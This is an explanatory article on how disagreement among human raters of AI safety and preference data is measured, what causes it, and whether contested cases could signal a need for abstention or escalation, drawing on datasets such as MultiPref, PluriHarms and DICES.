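# Using disagreement among human raters as a safety signal

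## Rater disagreement and how it is measured

AI developers hire raters to label requests as safe or harmful, score models' answers, or choose the better of two answers. Developers use the results to train and test models. Raters often disagree about the same item. Most developers then merge the ratings into a single label, for example by majority vote. This step, called aggregation, removes the disagreement from the data.

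In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreements among raters in MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 prompts with two model answers each. One prompt was "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer told the user that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, while the other listed methods. Four raters compared the two answers and disagreed on which was better.

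One proposal is to treat such a split as a reason for caution. If people cannot agree whether a model should answer, perhaps the model should not decide alone. It could decline to answer (abstention), ask what the pet has been doing, or hand the decision to a person or another system (deferral). The developer could also send the case to additional or more expert reviewers, such as a vet or the staff who write its content policy (escalation).

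A split vote is any item on which raters gave different answers, even if the cause was a misplaced click. A contested case is an item on which they still disagree after slips, unclear instructions and unstable answers are ruled out. The argument for caution concerns contested cases, but the raw data don't distinguish them from other split votes.

### How developers collect and use ratings

Some ratings concern a single item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave raters short conversations in which a person tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) instead used a scale from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help in trafficking children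 as the example for 100. Both teams collected around 100 ratings or more for each item in their main data, while most rating tasks use three to five raters, according to Aroyo and colleagues.

Other ratings compare two answers to the same prompt, called a preference pair. In MultiPref, raters chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, a similar collection of about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores gives the preference.

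Preference pairs are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. It works in five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts and has a model write two or more answers to each.
2. Raters say which answer they prefer.
3. The developer merges the votes on each pair, usually by majority.
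4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the merged results. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training raises the number for preferred answers relative to rejected ones, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference.
5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

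The reward model replaces the raters in the last step, so the language model learns about their opinions only what the reward model has learned. Merging the ratings gives a pair that raters decided by 4–0 the same label as one they decided by 3–1. Some data contains no record of disagreement because only one person rated each pair. In other cases the developer deliberately removes disagreement, as in the original public release of HelpSteer2, which left out the samples with high disagreement.

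### Measures of disagreement on a small table of votes

The votes below are invented. Four raters label eight requests as safe (S) or unsafe (U).

| Request | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Agreeing pairs of raters | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | S | S | S | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | S | S | S | S | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| C | S | S | S | U | 50% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
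| D | U | U | S | S | 33% | 1 | 0.25 |
| E | U | S | U | S | 33% | 1 | 0.25 |
| F | S | U | S | U | 33% | 1 | 0.25 |
| G | U | U | U | U | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| H | U | U | U | U | 100% | 0 | 0 |

*Percent agreement*, the simplest measure, is the percentage of rater pairs that agree. Four raters form six pairs. Three of the six agree on request C, and only two on request D. The average over all eight requests is 69%.

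That figure flatters the raters, since some matches happen by luck: two people who label by tossing a coin will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when there are two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters 1 and 2 agree on six of the eight requests, or 75%. Each chose "unsafe" half the time, so by chance they would both choose "unsafe" on a quarter of requests and "safe" on another quarter. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. A common rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

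*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha also handles missing votes and ordered or numerical scales, which suits crowdsourced data where few people rate everything. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled votes of all raters. In the table, 15 of the 32 votes are "unsafe", so chance agreement is (15/32)² + (17/32)², or about 0.50. Alpha is 0.37, or 0.39 with the small-sample correction in Krippendorff's full formula.

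Entropy and variance are calculated for one request at a time. *Entropy* measures how evenly the votes are spread over the options. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the options, where *p* is the share of raters who chose each one. A unanimous vote gives 0, and an even split between two options gives 1 bit. *Variance* measures how far the votes lie from their average. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, variance equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of raters who chose "unsafe", and its maximum is 0.25.

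Entropy and variance rank requests in the same order when raters have two options, but they can rank them differently on a longer scale. If half the raters give a request 40 out of 100 and the other half give it 60, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if half had given it 0 and half 100. The variance is 100 in the first case and 2,500 in the second. Li and colleagues report both measures for their prompts. One of their examples of high disagreement is a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

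### Why overall agreement does not locate contested cases

In a second invented batch of eight requests, again with four raters, the raters agree unanimously on three, two as "unsafe" and one as "safe". The other five split 3–1, four of them in favour of "safe". As in the first batch, there are 15 "unsafe" votes, average agreement is 69%, and alpha is 0.37. Yet three requests in the first batch divide the raters evenly, and none in the second do. A developer who saw only average agreement and alpha could not tell the batches apart or identify requests D, E and F.

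Real datasets have the same limitation. Using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low by the usual rule of thumb. When the team looked at individual pairs, setting aside those with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They could identify those pairs only because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual votes, since earlier releases contained only merged labels.

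Chance correction can also mislead when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is in ordinary traffic. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 95% of labels fall in one category. Chance agreement is then 0.905, so two raters who agree on 90% of items get a kappa of −0.053. Such a low score reflects the mix of items as much as the raters' judgement. A high score doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since raters who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong answer. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these metrics, therefore treats agreement as an indicator that depends on context rather than an absolute measure of quality.

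The useful quantity for a safety signal is the spread of votes on each item. Measuring it requires several raters per item and a record of each rater's vote.

### From error to information to a value in itself

The older view treats disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979) gave this view its classic mathematical form in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They considered patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers. Their method estimates how often each doctor errs without knowing the patient's true response. It starts with a guess at the true answers and uses that guess to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then uses the error rates to weight the doctors' answers and improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the results stabilize.

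The outcome can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters vote for category 1 and another votes for category 2. The two in the majority are prone to false alarms: they put 40% and 30% of true category 2 items in category 1. The dissenter does so with only 20%, and misses just 10% of true category 1 items. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probability of these three votes gives:

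- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.89, although most raters chose the other one.

This improves on majority voting where a true answer exists. It also gives a measure of certainty for each label, which kappa and alpha do not. But the model assumes that each item has one true category. Applied to the question about disciplining a pet, it would attribute the split to rater error and could return a label with high certainty even though people remain divided. That certainty would describe only the model's estimate of the category it assumes to be true.

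Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the assumption itself. Their approach, CrowdTruth, asks many people to interpret the same item and keeps the full count of their choices. In their main example, crowd workers chose which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence from a medical text expressed between two highlighted terms. For a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, all 13 choices were "treats". For a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply, 16 choices were spread over eight options, and none received more than five. A careful reader would expect this difference, because the second sentence only hints at the "treats" relation.

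To decide which votes to accept, CrowdTruth compares each worker with the others and flags those who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely match anyone. It first sets aside the least clear sentences, so that workers do not look careless because they drew a difficult batch. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, because the rules forced workers into choices they did not believe in. The method needs more workers than most projects pay for. In their experiments, the pattern of votes became stable at about 15 workers per sentence, though they note that the number probably varies by subject. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper on the method, attributes the usual failure to record disagreement to small groups of raters and majority voting.

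The article's broader thesis, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", goes well beyond this evidence. Even if split votes point to unclear sentences, many questions may still have a right answer.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reserves the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and treats attention slips and similar mistakes as errors. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. The paper divides existing methods into those that resolve the differences and those that learn from them. The first group aggregates votes or discards items with low agreement. The second uses the individual votes or soft labels, which keep the share of raters behind each option, such as 60/40. The paper also brings together several research traditions that had used different names for similar ideas,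 including perspectivism, the view that differing labels can each be valid and should be kept in the data.

In *Position*, Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank (2026) argue that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. On this view, a dataset that erases minority opinions is defective even if the model trained on it performs just as well. The paper presents no new experiments, and Xu and colleagues concede that variation costs money to keep and is still hard to tell apart from error. They also distinguish disagreement from indifference, since four raters who all call a tie do not disagree. For settings that need a single decision, they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and publish the dissenting opinions beside it.

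Newer ideas about disagreement have not displaced the older practice of treating it as technical noise. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven major conferences on AI, language technology and human-computer interaction. They describe a "consensus trap", in which the search for one correct label leads researchers to continue this practice.

### Three separate claims about disagreement

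Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that rater disagreement improves models, that it should be represented, and that it signals risk. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and one can be true where another is false.

Results are mixed on whether using rater disagreement in training improves a model's performance. Plank cites work in which discarding items with low agreement made models worse. But learning directly from individual votes had shown more promise for images than for language, where evidence was scarce. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a hate-speech classifier once on majority labels and once on soft labels. The soft labels made its confidence slightly more realistic but barely changed its score against the majority label.

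The claim that disagreement deserves representation is moral and political. Xu and colleagues would keep minority views in the data whether or not those views made a model more accurate, so performance scores cannot show whether the claim is right.

The proposal to treat a split vote as a reason for caution rests on the empirical claim that disagreement warns of risk. For this claim to hold, systems must do more harm, or make worse mistakes, on the items that divide raters. Abstaining, asking a question or sending the case to a person must also prevent more damage than it causes through delay, cost and unhelpful refusals.

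Whether a disagreement reflects views that deserve representation is a separate question from whether it signals a safety problem. In MultiPref, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better for someone choosing between a gold and a silver necklace. Both preferences may deserve representation, but neither answer puts anyone in danger. If two raters noticed a veiled threat in a message and two missed it, the two who missed it would not hold a view of harm that needs representing, and their votes might make a classifier worse. Their disagreement with the other raters would still be an excellent reason to have someone review the message again.

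Khurana and colleagues built a system that acts on estimated disagreement. New text has no rater votes, so the system has to predict them. For hate speech, the team trained a small model of each rater who had labelled more than 2,000 examples, and combined the outputs into an estimated crowd vote. The system compares that estimate with the classifier's own probabilities, gives the classifier's answer if the two are close, and abstains otherwise. The method performed about as well as existing abstention methods on hate speech, and outperformed them on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

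A classifier can match the estimated crowd even when the crowd is split. If both are divided 50/50, the distance between them is zero, and a test based on distance alone would accept the classifier's answer. The team therefore also tried adding the entropy of the classifier's output to the score. Their evaluation measures how many items the classifier can answer at a given level of accuracy. It treats a wrong answer about a dangerous message as no worse than one about a harmless message, so the results support abstention as a way to reduce labelling errors but do not show whether it prevents harm.

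## Why raters split, and how to tell the causes apart

Zhang and colleagues read individual split votes to find out what had divided the raters. They built a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes, from 100 randomly chosen split pairs in each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would pick the same causes.

| Class | Cause | What divided the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
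|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the prompt to answer, as with "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which text reads better, as with a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
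| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Declining on safety grounds, as with the question about disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining because the task seems impossible, as with a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all, as with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
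| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken outputs | Whether an answer contains an error, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

Style and unclear prompts account for most of the disagreement in both datasets. Refusals account for at most 45% of the disagreement in MultiPref, which is the total of the four refusal rows. In HelpSteer2, those rows add up to only 8%.

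This mix of causes makes raw disagreement a poor safety signal. Raters split on about 3,900 of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs. If 16% of those involved safety refusals, that is roughly 620 pairs, so a developer who sent every split pair to safety reviewers would be sending them about six pairs for each one that involved a safety refusal. The estimate is rough because it rests on a small sample that the researchers sorted by hand, and they sometimes disagreed about the causes (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

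Asking raters only whether an answer is safe would avoid most splits over length and format. Raters would still split because of misread instructions, vague rules and missing information.

### Ratings that express no stable preference

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. That assumes raters prefer the answers they pick. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no stable preference. It starts from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents had no opinion but still gave an answer, called a non-attitude, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

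Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- A *non-attitude* carries no information about the rater's values.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of 10% mortality.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misread it.
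- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across wordings, and fits the rater's other views.

They looked for these types in two existing datasets. In PRISM, raters scored a chatbot's answers throughout whole conversations. In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful requests were.

Some people in PRISM scored the same prompt and answer from the same model more than once, so the team could check whether their scores were consistent. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The team called this a non-attitude, since it is hard to imagine what opinion could produce those scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called this a constructed preference, since a reader might see the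 answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. In a third case, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

Of the 44 cases, the team classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so this doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' sense of what a person could have an opinion about. The team classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but it had defined the category with such content in mind. Some of the swings in ratings may also reflect the conversation around the answer.

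PluriHarms tested raters' consistency with seven pairs of similar prompts. It judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. On the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. On the other pairs, raters scored the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. The most extreme case involved two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The same rater gave 100 to a prompt about overriding the boron controls and ignoring the alarms, and 0 to one about manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

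Seven pairs is a very small sample, and one researcher decided which of them were equivalent. For the reactor prompts, raters as a group scored the first version 15 points higher than the second, so they were not just answering at random. Either the wording swayed many of them in the same direction, or they saw a difference that the researcher did not.

### Less consistent raters and lower harm scores

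Ghafouri and colleagues found in PluriHarms that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. A large enough group would partly cancel out random noise in the ratings, but it would not cancel out this pattern.

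The team then simulated the small panels that developers use. For each prompt, it repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view, treating a score of 50 as the threshold for harmful. It compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent raters or only from the less consistent ones. The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives a lower figure. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 (about 11%) flipped when panels used only consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they used only inconsistent raters. The 18.6% appears to add the two comparisons together.

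The team measured inconsistency by dividing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they varied in random sets of the same rater's scores. This measure is separate from the repeat and rewording tests. Suppose two raters see five requests about weapons, ranging from a history question to instructions for a bomb. One scores them all around 80, and the other scores them from 5 to 100. Other things being equal, the second rater will count as less consistent, though that rater may have read more carefully. Some of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from the measure itself.

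A filter that looks like neutral quality control can make safety labels stricter, and the experiment doesn't show whether the stricter labels are more accurate. Developers would also find it hard to identify inconsistent raters in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences between raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their argument:

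- *Better statistical models could absorb the noise.* They reply that the four types need different treatment, and that a single noise term cannot distinguish a rating with no opinion behind it from one that holds only under a certain wording.
- *Errors average out at scale.* They reply that systematic errors do not, and point to the lower harm scores.
- *The raters were just inattentive.* They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content.
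- *Testing costs too much.* They reply that even a small set of repeated items helps.
- *Human feedback will matter less as models learn from other signals.* They accept that this may happen, but say that safety training and evaluation still depend on it.

They also concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across RLHF data, or whether filtering would produce better reward models. Their evidence shows that safety data contains unstable ratings and that handling them differently can change labels. It is too limited to estimate what share of split votes unstable ratings cause.

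### Repeated and reworded items

The available tests work by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. The simplest gives the same rater the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Choose 5–8% of each rater's items at random for repetition, with a mix of content types.
2. Show each one again in a later session, or at least 20 items later, so that the rater is less likely to remember the first answer.
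3. Collect at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and calculate how often the answers match.
4. Review or exclude raters who change their answers too often.

Repeating 5% of a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Few researchers run such repeat tests. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported one. One experienced rater interviewed for the paper was not sure that anyone had ever run one.

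A small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how often raters change their preferences. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Because the questions were their own, they had more reason than most raters to hold an opinion.

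Such instability can split a vote even when raters share the same preference. Suppose all raters lean towards the same answer, but each picks it only 80% of the time. A rater will then match their own earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, as in the experiment. Four such raters will be unanimous in 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41% of cases and split in the other 59%, including 15% where they divide two against two. This is only an illustration, because it ignores ties and assumes that every pair is equally hard. But it shows that a developer cannot tell from a single round of votes whether raters who split actually hold different views.

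The rewording test keeps the rater and the request the same and changes the wording of the question. Writing the second version is difficult. "How dangerous is this prompt?" is a fair alternative to "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt," but "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second criterion to "Is this response accurate?" The same rater can score both versions some days apart. Giving each version to different raters is easier, but a gap between the scores may then reflect differences between the two groups. If scores change with the wording, the developer should rewrite the question before drawing any conclusion from the split.

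Neither test reveals a stable misunderstanding. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true claim that lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. A rater without medical knowledge might mark it false both times in a repeat test, and so pass. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also pass, even if a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To find such cases, a developer has to learn why the raters chose as they did.

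### Written reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from legitimate differences by having raters review their own reasons. The raters' task was natural language inference, in which a rater reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This task has little to do with safety, but the method would work for any kind of label.

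1. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each item without names, including their own.
3. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label.
4. The team counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still approved of their own reason.

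In one item, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered that the second statement neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, because the first gives no maximum price. One rater thought that it follows, and one thought that it contradicts the first. On review, these last two both rejected their own reasons. The other two were right, so the three-way split came from mistakes.

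When raters checked their own work, they did not approve 221 of their 1,933 reasons, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items (38%). Removing labels that the raters who gave them no longer supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other raters approved raised it to 0.69. Real differences remained after both checks, as the average item had 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after raters checked their own work and 1.28 after they checked each other's.

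The error rate would probably be lower in ordinary data, because the team took its items from a collection that had divided earlier raters. The rate may also count some changes of mind as errors, because raters saw the others' reasons while reviewing their own, and those who withdrew a label may have either noticed a slip or been persuaded. The time required is another obstacle. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or around 20 minutes per item.

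Chew and colleagues reanalysed this dataset to see whether the disagreement came from difficult items or from lasting differences between raters. They concluded that lasting differences mattered more, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Raters varied widely in how often they rejected their own labels, but this may only mean that some people judge their own work more strictly. When the raters judged everyone's reasons, the items mattered almost as much as who was judging. Certain raters also tended to accept each other's reasoning, a smaller effect that is closer to what one would expect from different ways of reading. With only four raters, these estimates are weak evidence about people in general.

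### Clearer rules, more context and discussion

Another approach is to change the instructions and see whether the split disappears. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) gave three groups of raters different instructions for labelling hate speech. The first group said whether they personally found a post hateful, and reached a kappa of 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no better than the first, at 0.15. A developer whose policy is a one-line definition can therefore expect many splits that a fuller policy would prevent.

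Raters can agree on how to apply detailed rules and still disagree about harm. The second group agreed on what the guidelines required, but its members may have disagreed with the guidelines as much as the first group disagreed with each other. Aroyo and Welty likewise found that stricter rules can force people into choices they do not believe in. A developer can learn more by asking raters both whether each item breaks the written rule and whether they personally consider it harmful. A split on the first question suggests a gap in the rule. If raters agree on the first and split on the second, the rule is clear but they dispute its content. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each item. Developers could then see whether two raters read the same rule differently or used different rules.

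Sometimes the rules are clear but the item leaves out something the rater needs to know. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates this problem from disagreement between raters by recording how unsure each rater is as well as how far apart the group is. When individual raters are unsure, the system adds context, such as the comment a post was replying to. When they are sure but disagree, a new group rates the item, discusses it and writes a guideline for similar cases.

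They tested this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. Among the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for words and 26% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22% for words but only 11% for comments. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2% for words and 4% for comments, perhaps because people who know more about a case find more to disagree about. In a simulation that matched the remedy to the problem, both individual uncertainty and disagreement fell, but the effect was not statistically significant once items that needed no remedy were included.

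Disputed labels usually end in adjudication, where the raters discuss them or a senior reviewer decides. Either way the result is a single label, which does not show whether the losing side had made a mistake or held a different view. Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who judged the safety of AI answers on mental health to their different professional frameworks and norms. If adjudicators record whether each rater withdrew their label or stood by it, as in *VariErr NLI*, a developer can keep both the final label and a record of the dispute.

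### Inferring each rater's working rules

Written reasons take time, and people often cannot say accurately why they made a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, therefore work out each rater's rules from the labels alone. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists features that might matter for safety, such as a mention of a weapon or a user asking for advice.
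2. Another model marks which features appear in each text, without judging whether they are harmful.
3. For each rater, the team fits a simple model that predicts "unsafe" when certain combinations of features appear.
4. The team compares the rules of different raters, or compares one rater's rules with rules fitted to expert labels.

To check the method, the team told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference from their labels. The simple models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels from ordinary AI raters.

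The team then applied the method to 350 conversations from DICES, the dataset of attempts to provoke a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot. They marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the chatbot answered well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question that could keep a harmful discussion going. The experts had labelled such answers safe, but Oesterling and colleagues note that the policy did not specify how to treat them.

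The method also showed differences between raters by age and education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly talked about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with a college degree were more likely to object than those with a high school education or less.

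These splits call for different responses, but a majority vote would treat them all alike. If people have misread the task, the developer should explain it again and collect new labels. If the policy doesn't cover changing the subject, its writers need to decide how to treat it. The reaction to the flat-Earth conversation may reflect different views of how a chatbot should deal with false beliefs, and clarifying the policy would only mean choosing one of them. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vague policy and conflicting values are often hard to distinguish, since clarifying a rule can mean taking sides. The inferred rules are also approximations. They show which features go along with a person's labels, but a person has to decide whether a rule looks like a misunderstanding or a principle.

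### A treatment for each cause

The wrong remedy can hurt the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of people, though the task was more likely unclear or impossible. From 132 publications and ten interviews, they identify five sources of bad labels: error, ambiguous instructions, items with too little information, subjectivity, and raters the task was not meant for, such as an AI generating labels in a study of human preferences.

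Researchers disagree most about what to do with subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions, which suits a project that needs everyone to apply the same standard. Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to include different perspectives. Kraus and Kroll (2025) offer a way to combine the two in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They suggest first reducing the noise through good labelling practice, then treating the remaining disagreement as information. This order makes sense for a safety signal because only the last row of the table below describes a contested case.

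| Cause of the split | How to recognize it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or misread task | The rater withdraws the label on review, or the rater's inferred rules address the wrong question | Correct the label and retrain the rater |
| Non-attitude | The same rater's answers to the same item swing widely, and the content offers little to have an opinion about | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
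| Constructed preference | The answer changes with the wording | Rewrite the question or ask about each criterion separately, then rate again |
| Unclear or incomplete rule | Raters cite different rules or read one rule differently, and detailed guidelines bring them together | Have the policy's owners decide the point, then rate again |
| Missing information or underspecified prompt | Individual raters are unsure, or each answer fits a different reading | Add context, or ask the user what they meant |
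| Difference in taste | Reasons concern length, format or style | Keep the votes to model users' preferences, with no safety review |
| Unsuitable raters | Labels come from outside the intended group | Replace them with labels from the right people |
| Conflict of values or professional judgement | Raters understand the task and the rule, repeat their answers, and stand by them after reading the other side's reasons | Keep all the votes and send the case for further review |

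## How far people disagree about harm

Most safety datasets have only a few ratings per item, so they cannot show how a large group would split. A handful of research datasets have many more ratings or use expert raters, but few include a test of whether raters would repeat their answers. Without that test, it is hard to tell which split votes reflect real disagreement and which reflect inconsistent answers.

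### DICES: conversations with a chatbot

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, set the pattern for this work. In the larger of its two parts, 173 people in the United States and India labelled 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters on each. In the smaller part, 123 people in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations. The team wanted equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups, but fell somewhat short. After it removed 19 unreliable raters from the smaller part, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Gen Z, the youngest band.

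The total of more than 2.5 million ratings counts answers to individual questions. Each rater answered 16 or 24 safety questions per conversation, so raters assessed conversations closer to 115,000 times. A "Yes" to any question counts as a vote of "unsafe". By that rule, raters of the 350 conversations voted "safe" just over 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%.

In-house experts who write rating guidelines and oversee safety tests also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The large, diverse crowd was therefore more lenient than the experts, even under a rule that makes it easy to reach an "unsafe" verdict.

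These percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, because the people in the conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot and the team picked the 350 conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used the DICES data to study which groups of raters disagree with each other. They open with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called it unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). The history of racial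 violence offers an obvious explanation for this large gap, but neither group was unanimous.

Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or gender alone once they held other traits constant. Combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. But a statistical model that included such combinations predicted ratings about as well as one without them.

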